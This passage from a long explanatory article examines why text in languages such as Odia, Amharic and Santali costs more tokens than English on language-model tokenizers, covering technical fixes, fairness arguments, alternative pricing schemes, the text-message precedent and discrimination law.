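| Chinese (traditional) | 0.98 | Armenian | 0.80 |
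| Yiddish | 0.92 | Telugu | 0.77 |
| Hebrew | 0.87 | Shan | 0.76 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | Tamil | 0.73 |
| Vietnamese | 0.85 | Bengali | 0.72 |
| Urdu | 0.82 | Amharic | 0.62 |

High similarity shows that the new tokens did not completely change how the model processes the text, but it does not show that the answers stay correct. Churchill and Skiena point out that if a model gives nearly every sentence a similar representation, as it might, even a similarity of 0.999 would be meaningless. Checking for this requires the similarity between two unrelated sentences, which is missing. Averaging over a sentence can also hide the loss of one important word, such as "not". And if a small model understands little Amharic, even a perfect match would only preserve that poor understanding.

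New tokens are harder to use for writing text than for reading it, because the old pieces remain in the vocabulary and the model can still write the same character with them. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to the right character, split evenly between the new token and the first of the old pieces, and 40% to a wrong character. If it picks the most likely token, it writes the wrong character, because 40% is higher than either 30%. Churchill and Skiena call this "vote-splitting" and propose either adding the probabilities together before choosing or using the new tokens only for input. Input makes up only a third of the Odia support bot's bill, so the second option would leave most of the cost unchanged.

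The saving is also limited, since CLEAR Global's Amharic sentence would have a premium of about 3.5 even with one token per character. Only someone with access to the model's parameters can apply the method, so customers of closed models such as GPT or Claude cannot use it.

### Models that read bytes

A model could read bytes directly instead of using a fixed vocabulary, as Google's ByT5 does. The premium then equals the ratio of the byte counts. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* cites 3.51 for Burmese and 3.64 for Dzongkha, far below the worst premiums on ordinary tokenizers. But the sequences become much longer. CLEAR Global's sentence would go from 13 tokens to 69 bytes in English and from 78 tokens to 114 bytes in Amharic. The premium would drop from 6 to 1.65 only because the English sentence grew so much, and the Amharic speaker would be worse off.

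Newer designs therefore group the bytes before the main model processes them, and three of them do so in different ways:

- **MYTE** (2024) replaces long strings of bytes with short codes for meaningful parts of words, such as stems and endings. Someone first has to supply a dictionary of those parts for each language.
- **MAGNET** (2024), by Ahia and colleagues, has a separate component for each script that predicts where a group should end. The components can cut text in different scripts into groups at different rates, so that the same content produces more similar numbers of groups.
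- **Byte Latent Transformer** (2024), by Pagnoni and colleagues, uses a small model that predicts the next byte. A new group starts wherever that prediction is too uncertain. After *Addis Aba*, the remaining letters are almost certain, so they join the group. After the next space, many words are possible, so a new group begins.

H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu proposed in 2025, learns where to divide text together with the rest of the model. It outperformed models with ordinary tokenizers by a larger margin on Chinese and computer code than on English.

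Pagnoni and colleagues found that their model translated many lower-resource languages better than a comparable model with Llama 3's tokenizer. Their approach may not make token counts fairer, though. If the small model was trained on little Odia, its predictions in that language will be uncertain more often, and it will probably cut the text into more groups. A shortage of training text could therefore raise the cost even in a model without a vocabulary. Whether users paid more would also depend on whether the provider charged by the byte or by the group.

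None of the widely used models with public tokenizers works this way. The models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Meta all have fixed vocabularies, as does Google's open Gemma 4. Anthropic and Google don't publish the tokenizers for Claude and Gemini, but they also bill text by the token.

### The limits of a vocabulary

When a tokenizer's vocabulary size is fixed, giving more entries to one language leaves fewer for others. Arimbur and colleagues tested this by tripling the training text for the 44 languages on which their latest tokenizer used more tokens than GPT-4o's, while keeping the vocabulary at 200,019 entries. The new version used fewer tokens than GPT-4o's on 185 of 204 languages, up from 160, but it lost its lead on eight languages, including Greek, Korean and Swedish. Token counts for Indian languages and English also rose by a few per cent.

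Computer code also needs space in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Their latest tokenizer uses 3% to 22% more tokens for code than GPT-4o's, depending on the programming language, even after they added much more code to its training text. A company whose customers mostly write software might not accept that increase in exchange for cheaper prompts in Odia.

A larger vocabulary reduces competition between languages for entries. At 524,288 entries, the tokenizer with multi-word merges needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's on every language tested except German. But each entry needs an embedding, and the model must compute a score for it at every step, which adds proportionally more to small models. Adding 50,000 entries to Llama 3.2 1B would add about 100 million parameters, or 8% of the model. In a model a hundred times larger, the share would be well under 1%.

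Replacing a tokenizer is even more expensive, because a model's parameters are fitted to the tokens it saw in training and a new tokenizer would split text into different ones. Developers therefore usually change tokenizers only when they train a new model from scratch, and even then they sometimes keep the old one. OpenAI, for example, reused GPT-4o's tokenizer for GPT-5.

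## Whether the price difference is unfair

Researchers who measure token premiums often call them unfair. Ahia and colleagues describe speakers of many languages as "overcharged", Lundin and colleagues call for "fair pricing", and *The Hidden Cost of Tokenization* (2026), a position paper, treats tokenizer design as a matter of equity. These complaints can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

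| Complaint | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal price | Some people pay more than others for the same content | Token counts for matching text |
| Overcharging | The price exceeds the provider's cost by too much, or by more for some people than for others | The provider's costs |
| Unaffordable price | The price takes too large a share of people's income | Bills and incomes |
| Unequal burden | One rule applies to everyone but costs some groups more | Who speaks the affected languages |

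Silfverström found that a Swedish company pays at least 32% more than an English-speaking one for the same text on every model he tested. He gives the example of *meeting*, which is one token in GPT-6.1's vocabulary, while the Swedish *mötet* takes two. The price is unequal, but few Swedish companies would struggle to pay it. An Amharic speaker can face a price seven times the English one, usually on a much lower income. Whether the provider overcharges either of them depends on its costs, which the large providers don't publish for each request.

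### The argument for unfairness

The argument combines four factual claims with a moral principle:

1. The customer receives the same service in Odia as in English.
2. The Odia bill is higher because of the language.
3. Odia speakers are not responsible for the difference.
4. The provider could avoid it at a reasonable cost.
5. It is unfair to charge people more for the same service when they are not responsible for the difference and the seller could avoid it.

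Whether the service is the same depends on what the customer is buying. If customers are buying computation, the Odia speaker gets five times as much of it on o200k_base, and the bill is proportionate. But people rarely want the computation itself. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) models a customer who values the text of a reply and doesn't care how the tokenizer split it, which seems a fair description of most users. If the Odia reply is also worse, the case that the price difference is unfair is stronger.

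Language causes a higher bill when the model is the same, but not across the market as a whole, since an Odia chat on GPT-5 mini costs less than an English chat on GPT-4o. The complaint is therefore about what each provider charges for a given model.

Odia speakers often do not pay for the prompts themselves. According to IT之家, the coalition that tested 200 languages says a startup in Bangalore may pay more for each prompt and reply than a competitor in Austin. The startup can accept a lower profit, raise its prices or leave the language out. If it leaves the language out, speakers pay nothing extra but get no service, which a comparison of bills would miss.

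The claim about responsibility is the easiest to defend. People don't choose their first language, and no community chose its alphabet with tokenizers in mind. IT之家 gives the example of Asturian, a language of northern Spain with few speakers and no text in the Common Crawl data. Its speakers benefit because it uses Latin letters and resembles Italian and other Romance languages that the data covers. Odia has tens of millions of speakers, but few other languages use its script.

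How much of the price difference developers can avoid varies widely. Better tokenizers already remove most of the extra tokens for Odia, Santali and Amharic but only about half for Hindi, and developers rarely change a tokenizer until they train a new model. The argument that the difference is unfair because it is avoidable is therefore strong against a premium of 5 on a model that a company trains from scratch today, but weak against a premium of 1.3.

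Pratyush Choudhury, an Indian investor quoted by IT之家, doubts that complete equality between languages is realistic, but thinks that large gaps lasting for years need a justification and a plan for reducing them.

People could also dispute the moral principle, though the condition about avoidability makes it fairly modest. A courier who charges more to deliver to a remote island is not obviously unfair to the islanders, because the longer trip costs more whatever the courier does. The islanders would have a better complaint if the extra cost came from a slow route that the courier kept using out of habit.

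Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that developers should aim for comparable performance and access across languages "regardless of whether by design or by chance", so their argument doesn't depend on whether anyone meant to disadvantage Odia speakers. They also worry that differences in the cost of access could widen existing differences in economic opportunity. CLEAR Global's test sentence expresses the same principle, that people should benefit from AI regardless of their language.

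### Extra tokens cost the provider money

The most obvious objection to calling the price difference unfair is that an Odia reply takes more computing. Artola Velasco and colleagues call a fixed price per token a natural choice for a provider that has to cover the cost of generating the text.

The objection is a good answer to the claim that providers overcharge Odia speakers. Suppose that generating a million tokens costs a provider $4 and that it charges $10, as OpenAI does for GPT-4o output. A reply of 400 English tokens then sells for 0.4 cents and costs the provider 0.16 cents. The same reply in Odia takes 2,000 tokens, so it sells for 2 cents and costs the provider 0.8 cents. The provider keeps 60% of the price in both languages. A critic could still object that it makes five times as much profit in cents on the Odia reply, but the markup is the same. On long texts, the markup may even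 be lower for Odia, because each token can take more energy to generate.

Ahia and colleagues had no data on OpenAI's costs. They use "overcharged" to mean that a fixed rate per token makes some people pay more than others for the same content.

The objection is weaker against that complaint, because the number of tokens depends partly on which tokenizer the provider chooses. The Odia reply takes about 2,000 tokens with o200k_base but would take fewer than 600 with Sarvam-30B's tokenizer. Most of the computing that the Odia customer pays for would be unnecessary with a different vocabulary.

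People sometimes reject a price difference even when it follows costs. Insurers in the European Union could once charge men and women different prices if statistics showed that their risks differed. In 2011, in the *Test-Achats* case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that allowed this, even though the differences in average risk were real. Since December 2012, insurers have had to offer new customers the same price regardless of sex. The case is only a partial parallel because EU law protects sex far more explicitly than language.

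### Tokens the model never generated

A provider could also overcharge by billing for more tokens than the model used. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that charging per token gives providers an incentive to do this, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model writes *Damascus* as *Dam* and *ascus*, the provider could report *Da*, *ma*, *s* and *cus* and charge for four tokens instead of two, and the customer would see the same word.

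One study tested a method that splits output tokens further but reports the longer sequence only if the model could plausibly have produced it. With Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B, set to give fairly random output, the method raised the number of billed tokens by up to 11.2%. Under stricter limits on which tokens the model could pick, the increase was 1.8% or 0.28%. The study shows that a provider could profit from this method, but it doesn't accuse any provider of using it.

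This kind of cheating would probably hurt English speakers more than speakers of N'Ko. An English token covers four or five letters, so it can be split into smaller tokens, but text that a tokenizer has already cut into single bytes can't be split further.

### Writing in English instead

Many of today's users know English and can avoid the premium by writing in it. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that a smaller share of people use AI in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. It suggests that early users in low-income countries are mostly wealthier people, who may do office work and speak English, French or Chinese.

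A survey of a product's users can't show that its price is acceptable to everyone else. If high prices and poor answers keep out people who speak only Amharic, the survey will include few of them. Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025) puts the number of English speakers at 1.52 billion, less than a fifth of the world's population.

Switching to English also doesn't work for a business that serves the public. Patients at a clinic in Odisha will describe their symptoms in Odia and need replies they can read. Bilingual users can switch, but if their English is weaker they may leave out a detail or misunderstand the answer, and the price doesn't reflect those errors.

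### Falling prices and flat rates

According to IT之家, Reddy, the head of the AI company Maya Research, told Rest of World that the direct effect of the cost differences should fade because token prices fall quickly. If every price fell by 90%, an Odia chat on GPT-4o would cost 0.3 cents instead of 3, and an English one 0.06 cents instead of 0.6. Far more people could afford the Odia chat, but it would still cost five times as much as the English one, so the complaint about unequal prices would remain. Reddy also says that AI companies will have to redesign their tokenizers to narrow the gap between languages.

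Prices fall mainly for a given level of ability, and the best models are not getting cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's standard rates are four times GPT-4o's for input and five times for output. Models also use more tokens per task than they did in 2023, because many now reason before they answer. A customer who always uses the newest model may therefore not pay less.

Many people don't pay per token, because they use a free plan or a monthly subscription. Whether the premium affects them depends on how the plan limits use. In 2025 OpenAI limited free users of ChatGPT by the number of messages, while the limit on Anthropic's Claude depended on the length of the messages and of the conversation. Odia and English speakers can send the same number of messages under a message limit, but if the limit depends on tokens and the premium is 5, an Odia speaker gets about a fifth as much conversation for the same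 monthly fee.

When a plan's price doesn't depend on token use, the seller pays for the extra tokens. tianpan.co's *The Tokenizer Tax* (2026), a blog post for software teams, describes a company that charges everyone the same prices, although its costs vary by user language. Serving a Spanish user costs 55% more than serving an English one, a Japanese user about twice as much, and an Arabic or Bengali user over three times as much. The Arabic and Bengali figures look high for OpenAI's current tokenizers, on which Roy and colleagues found ratios of 1.44 and 1.56 respectively, but the pattern is plausible.

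Suppose a company sells a chatbot running on GPT-4o for $2 a month, and each customer has 100 chats of the length in the support-bot example. An English-speaking customer costs the company 60 cents and an Odia-speaking one about $3, so it loses about a dollar a month on every Odia speaker. It could accept the loss, stop supporting Odia, shorten the replies, or switch Odia users to a cheaper model without telling them, so charging everyone the same price doesn't guarantee that Odia speakers get the same service.

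### Who can afford it

Ahia and colleagues compared the cost of their 2023 experiments in each language with the Human Development Index of the country where most of its speakers live. The index combines life expectancy, education and income per person. In the table, a negative number in the cost columns means languages from less developed countries cost more. A positive number in the quality columns means languages from more developed countries got better results.

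| Task | Cost, Spearman | Cost, Pearson | Quality, Spearman | Quality, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | −0.41 | −0.60 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Summarizing news in the same language | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.44 | −0.57 |
| Summarizing news in another language | −0.41 | −0.45 | −0.18 | 0.24 |

People in poorer countries tended to face higher prices in all three tasks, and this pattern remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Speakers from richer countries got better results in fact-checking but worse ones in same-language summarization. Ahia and colleagues conclude that people in less developed countries pay more and often get less from the model, but only the fact-checking results clearly support the claim about quality. The opposite result for summarization may not mean much, because automatic scores for summaries are hard to compare between languages.

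Even the link between a country's level of development and the cost of prompting in its languages is only moderate, and it has probably weakened. OpenAI's newer tokenizer cut the premium for most Indian languages from about 5 to about 2. Swedish, spoken in one of the most developed countries, has a premium of 1.35 on GPT-6.1 Sol, and Somide found the same figure, measured per word, for Hausa on o200k_base. The link is still clear among the languages with the highest premiums, such as Amharic, Odia, Santali and N'Ko.

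A national index also gives little information about the people who would use a model. Someone who has ten chats a day with GPT-5, each with 800 input and 400 output tokens in English and no reasoning, would pay $1.50 a month in English and about $10.50 in Amharic. Average income is roughly $85,000 a year in the United States and $1,000 in Ethiopia.

| User | Monthly bill | Share of average income |
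|---|---|---|
| American, in English | $1.50 | 0.02% |
| Ethiopian, in English | $1.50 | 1.8% |
| Ethiopian, in Amharic | $10.50 | 13% |

The American earns 85 times as much as the Ethiopian, and the token premium multiplies the Ethiopian's cost by 7. Removing the premium would help the Ethiopian a lot, but a dollar price that is trivial to the American would still be noticeable to the Ethiopian. Switching to Gemma 4, which Somide estimates to be far cheaper than GPT-5 for Amharic, would bring the monthly bill well below a dollar.

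*Nations Priced Out of Big AI Are Building With Frugal Models* (Chandran, 2026) describes startups and researchers in poorer countries who can't get the most advanced chips and instead build small models on top of open ones.

Most large providers also set their prices in dollars, as *Why is GPT-3 15.77x more expensive for certain languages?* pointed out, so when a local currency falls, the bill in that currency rises even if the dollar price and the number of tokens stay the same. When Nigeria let its currency float in June 2023, a dollar cost about 460 naira. A year later it cost about 1,500, so a monthly bill of $100 had more than tripled, from about 46,000 naira to 150,000. That increase is larger than the premium for Yoruba, one of Nigeria's main languages, which Roy and colleagues put at a factor of 2.37. The two effects multiply, and Somide's cost model for banks, clinics and farming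 services includes both.

The rupee has fallen less, from about 84 to the dollar in late 2024 to 94.40 in November 2026, when Arimbur and colleagues converted their support bot's bills. At the 2024 rate, the same bills would have been 11% lower in rupees. Sarvam AI sets its prices in rupees, which protects Indian customers from such changes, at least until it revises its price list.

### Charging by something other than the token

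A provider could keep its tokenizer but charge by the byte or character instead of the token. The Amharic version of CLEAR Global's sentence has 6 times as many tokens as the English one, 1.65 times as many bytes and 0.67 times as many characters, so which language is more expensive depends on the unit.

The change would make other customers pay more. Suppose a provider's traffic consists entirely of this sentence, 95% of it in English and 5% in Amharic, and the provider sets each new price to keep its total revenue the same. The table shows what one sentence would cost, in units of the old price of one token.

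| Charged by | English sentence | Amharic sentence | Amharic ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.00 |
| Byte | 15.7 | 26.0 | 1.65 |
| Request | 16.3 | 16.3 | 1.00 |
| Character | 16.5 | 11.0 | 0.67 |

If the provider charged by the character, the Amharic speaker would pay 86% less and the English speaker 27% more. The increase for English speakers depends on how much of the provider's traffic is in Amharic, and would be about 5% if that share were 1%.

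One objection to equal prices is that they make some users subsidise others. If computing costs half the old token price, an Amharic sentence costs the provider 39 units and brings in 11, and English speakers cover the loss. People accept similar subsidies elsewhere. Many countries require their postal service to charge the same for a letter whatever the distance, so customers in cities help pay for deliveries to villages. But governments regulate these postal services and usually protect or support them in return for following the rule. An AI company that voluntarily loses money on Amharic can be undercut by one that serves only English.

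Artola Velasco and colleagues support character prices for a different reason. They prove that a price that adds up token by token can remove the provider's incentive to misreport tokens only if it is also the sum of prices for each character in the reply. To test the effect on profit, they set a price per character from the average number of tokens per character in a model's replies to 600 prompts in many languages, then applied it to replies to 600 other prompts. The average profit margin stayed the same. With Llama 3.2 1B, the provider would have made money on 92% to 94% of replies. The losses came from replies with few characters per token, such as those to prompts in languages other than English.

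Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that those losses would give the provider a reason to improve its tokenizer. With token prices, the provider can have the opposite incentive. In the example above, a tokenizer that halved the number of Amharic tokens would halve the provider's profit on each Amharic sentence, though lower prices might bring in more customers. With character prices, the same tokenizer would save the provider 19.5 units on each sentence. Until it was ready, however, a provider charging by the character would do better with fewer Amharic customers.

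Charging per character would also help some users who have little reason to complain. Chinese takes about as many tokens as the average language in Latin letters, but far fewer characters, so Chinese users would pay much less than English users for about the same amount of computing. Charging per byte would remove most of that advantage. In Hindi, Unicode counts vowel marks as characters, so हिन्दी (*Hindi*) has six characters although a reader sees two written syllables. A provider could correct for these differences by setting a separate price for each character, which the proof allows, but customers would find the price list hard to understand.

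Google has charged by the character for some of its language models. The test version of its PaLM 2 service did so in 2023, when Ahia and colleagues called for research on whether this would be fairer. Google's cloud platform then charged by the character, not counting spaces, for its first Gemini models, but switched to tokens with Gemini 2.0. Translation services, including Google's own, have long charged by the character, so customers evidently accept it.

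A fixed price per request removes the price difference between languages, but then a one-line question costs as much as a question about a long contract. Providers would probably limit the length of a request, and if they set the limit in tokens, an Amharic contract would have to be a seventh as long as an English one.

Ahia and colleagues also mention renting a machine by the hour, which the AI company Hugging Face offers. The customer then pays for time instead of tokens. A small Odia service that leaves the machine idle most of the day would pay no more than an English one. A busy Odia service would need about five times as many machine hours as an English one, so it would again pay more.

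### Discounts by language or region

Ahia and colleagues' other proposal is to set prices by language or region, taking into account how well the model performs in each language. A discount by language would address the unequal price directly. For an Odia reply on GPT-4o to cost the same as an English one, OpenAI would have to charge $2 per million Odia tokens instead of $10. If generating a million tokens cost OpenAI $4, as in the earlier example, it would lose money on every Odia reply. The provider would also need a rule for text that mixes languages, such as Hinglish.

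A discount that accounted for performance would have to be bigger. GPT-4o answered 88.6% of the AfriMMLU exam questions correctly in English and 56.8% in Amharic, and Amharic cost about 7.4 times as much per word. Each correct answer in Amharic therefore cost about eleven times as much as one in English.

A regional discount does more to make models affordable than to equalize prices between languages. OpenAI introduced a similar discount for subscriptions in August 2025, when it launched the cheaper ChatGPT Go plan in India at 399 rupees a month. An Indian who writes in English gets the same low price as one who writes in Odia, and an Odia speaker in London gets no reduction. For a poor Amharic speaker in Ethiopia, a discount by region or by language would help, and the regional one would be easier to run because the provider already knows the customer's billing address.

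### The precedent of text messages

For decades, phone companies have charged more for texts in some alphabets than in others. A text message holds 140 bytes. The basic alphabet in the mobile standard, which covers English and several other languages in Latin letters, uses seven bits per character, so a message has room for 160 characters. Most other scripts need 16 bits per character, which leaves room for 70. A single character from outside the basic alphabet switches the whole message to the shorter limit. Longer texts are split into parts of 153 or 67 characters, and the sender usually pays for each part.

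The resulting difference is much smaller than with tokens. Both versions of CLEAR Global's sentence fit in one message, so they cost the same. A text ten times as long takes five messages in English and seven in Amharic, or 1.4 times as many. Because every letter in the longer alphabet takes the same space, the penalty per character can't rise much above 2.3, whereas Santali's token premium is almost 14.

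The phone industry tried to reduce the difference. Turkish uses Latin letters, but the basic alphabet lacks some of them, such as *ş* and *ğ*, so Turkish speakers often had only 70 characters per message. In 2008 the standards body 3GPP added a table of Turkish letters that lets a message hold more than 150 characters. It later added tables for Spanish, Portuguese and ten South Asian languages, including Hindi and Odia. But phones at both ends have to support the tables, and companies that send messages in bulk still commonly count 70 characters per message for Hindi. Better tokenizers likewise help only once developers put them into new products.

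Some services pay both penalties. In one of Somide's scenarios, a service that texts advice to farmers in Amharic would pay the AI provider for the extra tokens and the phone company for the extra messages.

### Publishing the price of each language

Better information would let customers choose, though it would not lower their bills. Ahia and colleagues argue that providers should be more open about their models' limits in different languages, since many users don't know how the system works. According to the tianpan.co blog post, most teams that sell AI features worldwide have never measured what each language costs them.

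Choudhury wants all the major AI companies to publish what tasks of equal difficulty cost in different languages, and to commit to measurable progress on the languages they support worst. The published costs would have to be amounts of money, because a ratio to English can make a model look good just because it handles English badly, as happens with Sarvam-1. The table shows what such a list might look like. It gives the cost in US cents of writing 1,000 FLORES-200 sentences, based on the token counts and prices that Arimbur and colleagues collected.

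| Model | English | Hindi | Odia | Santali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 41 | 131 | 358 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.2 | 8.2 | 26 | 72 |
| Sarvam 105B | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Outsiders can compile a list like this whenever they can count the tokens, as Roy and colleagues did for programming lessons. They can't easily measure the cost of a whole task, because the lengths of the reply and any hidden reasoning vary. Choudhury's proposal covers whole tasks, which the provider is in the best position to measure.

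OpenAI has published part of this information before. When it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it listed how many tokens the old and new tokenizers used for one short text in 20 languages. Gujarati fell from 145 tokens to 33 and English from 27 to 24. The list included six languages of India, all of which took fewer tokens than before, but not Odia or Santali. The only African language on it was Arabic.

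### Laws and regulators

No law or regulator appears to have dealt with token premiums. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act mainly addresses risks to safety and fundamental rights, not the accuracy of bills. Even a law on accurate billing would not help Odia speakers much, because a bill can list every token correctly and still be five times as high as the bill for the same text in English.

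Discrimination law fits the complaint about an unequal burden better. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers goods and services offered to the public. It prohibits indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts people of a certain racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the seller can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary.

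A uniform token price is a neutral rule of this kind, but a claim against it would face several difficulties. The directive covers ethnic origin but not language, so the claimant would have to show that language is a proxy for ethnic origin. The customer who pays the provider is often a company rather than an individual. Recovering the cost of computing is also a legitimate aim. The outcome would probably depend on whether the high token count was necessary. A tokenizer that encodes the same Odia text in less than a third of the tokens would be useful evidence that it was not.
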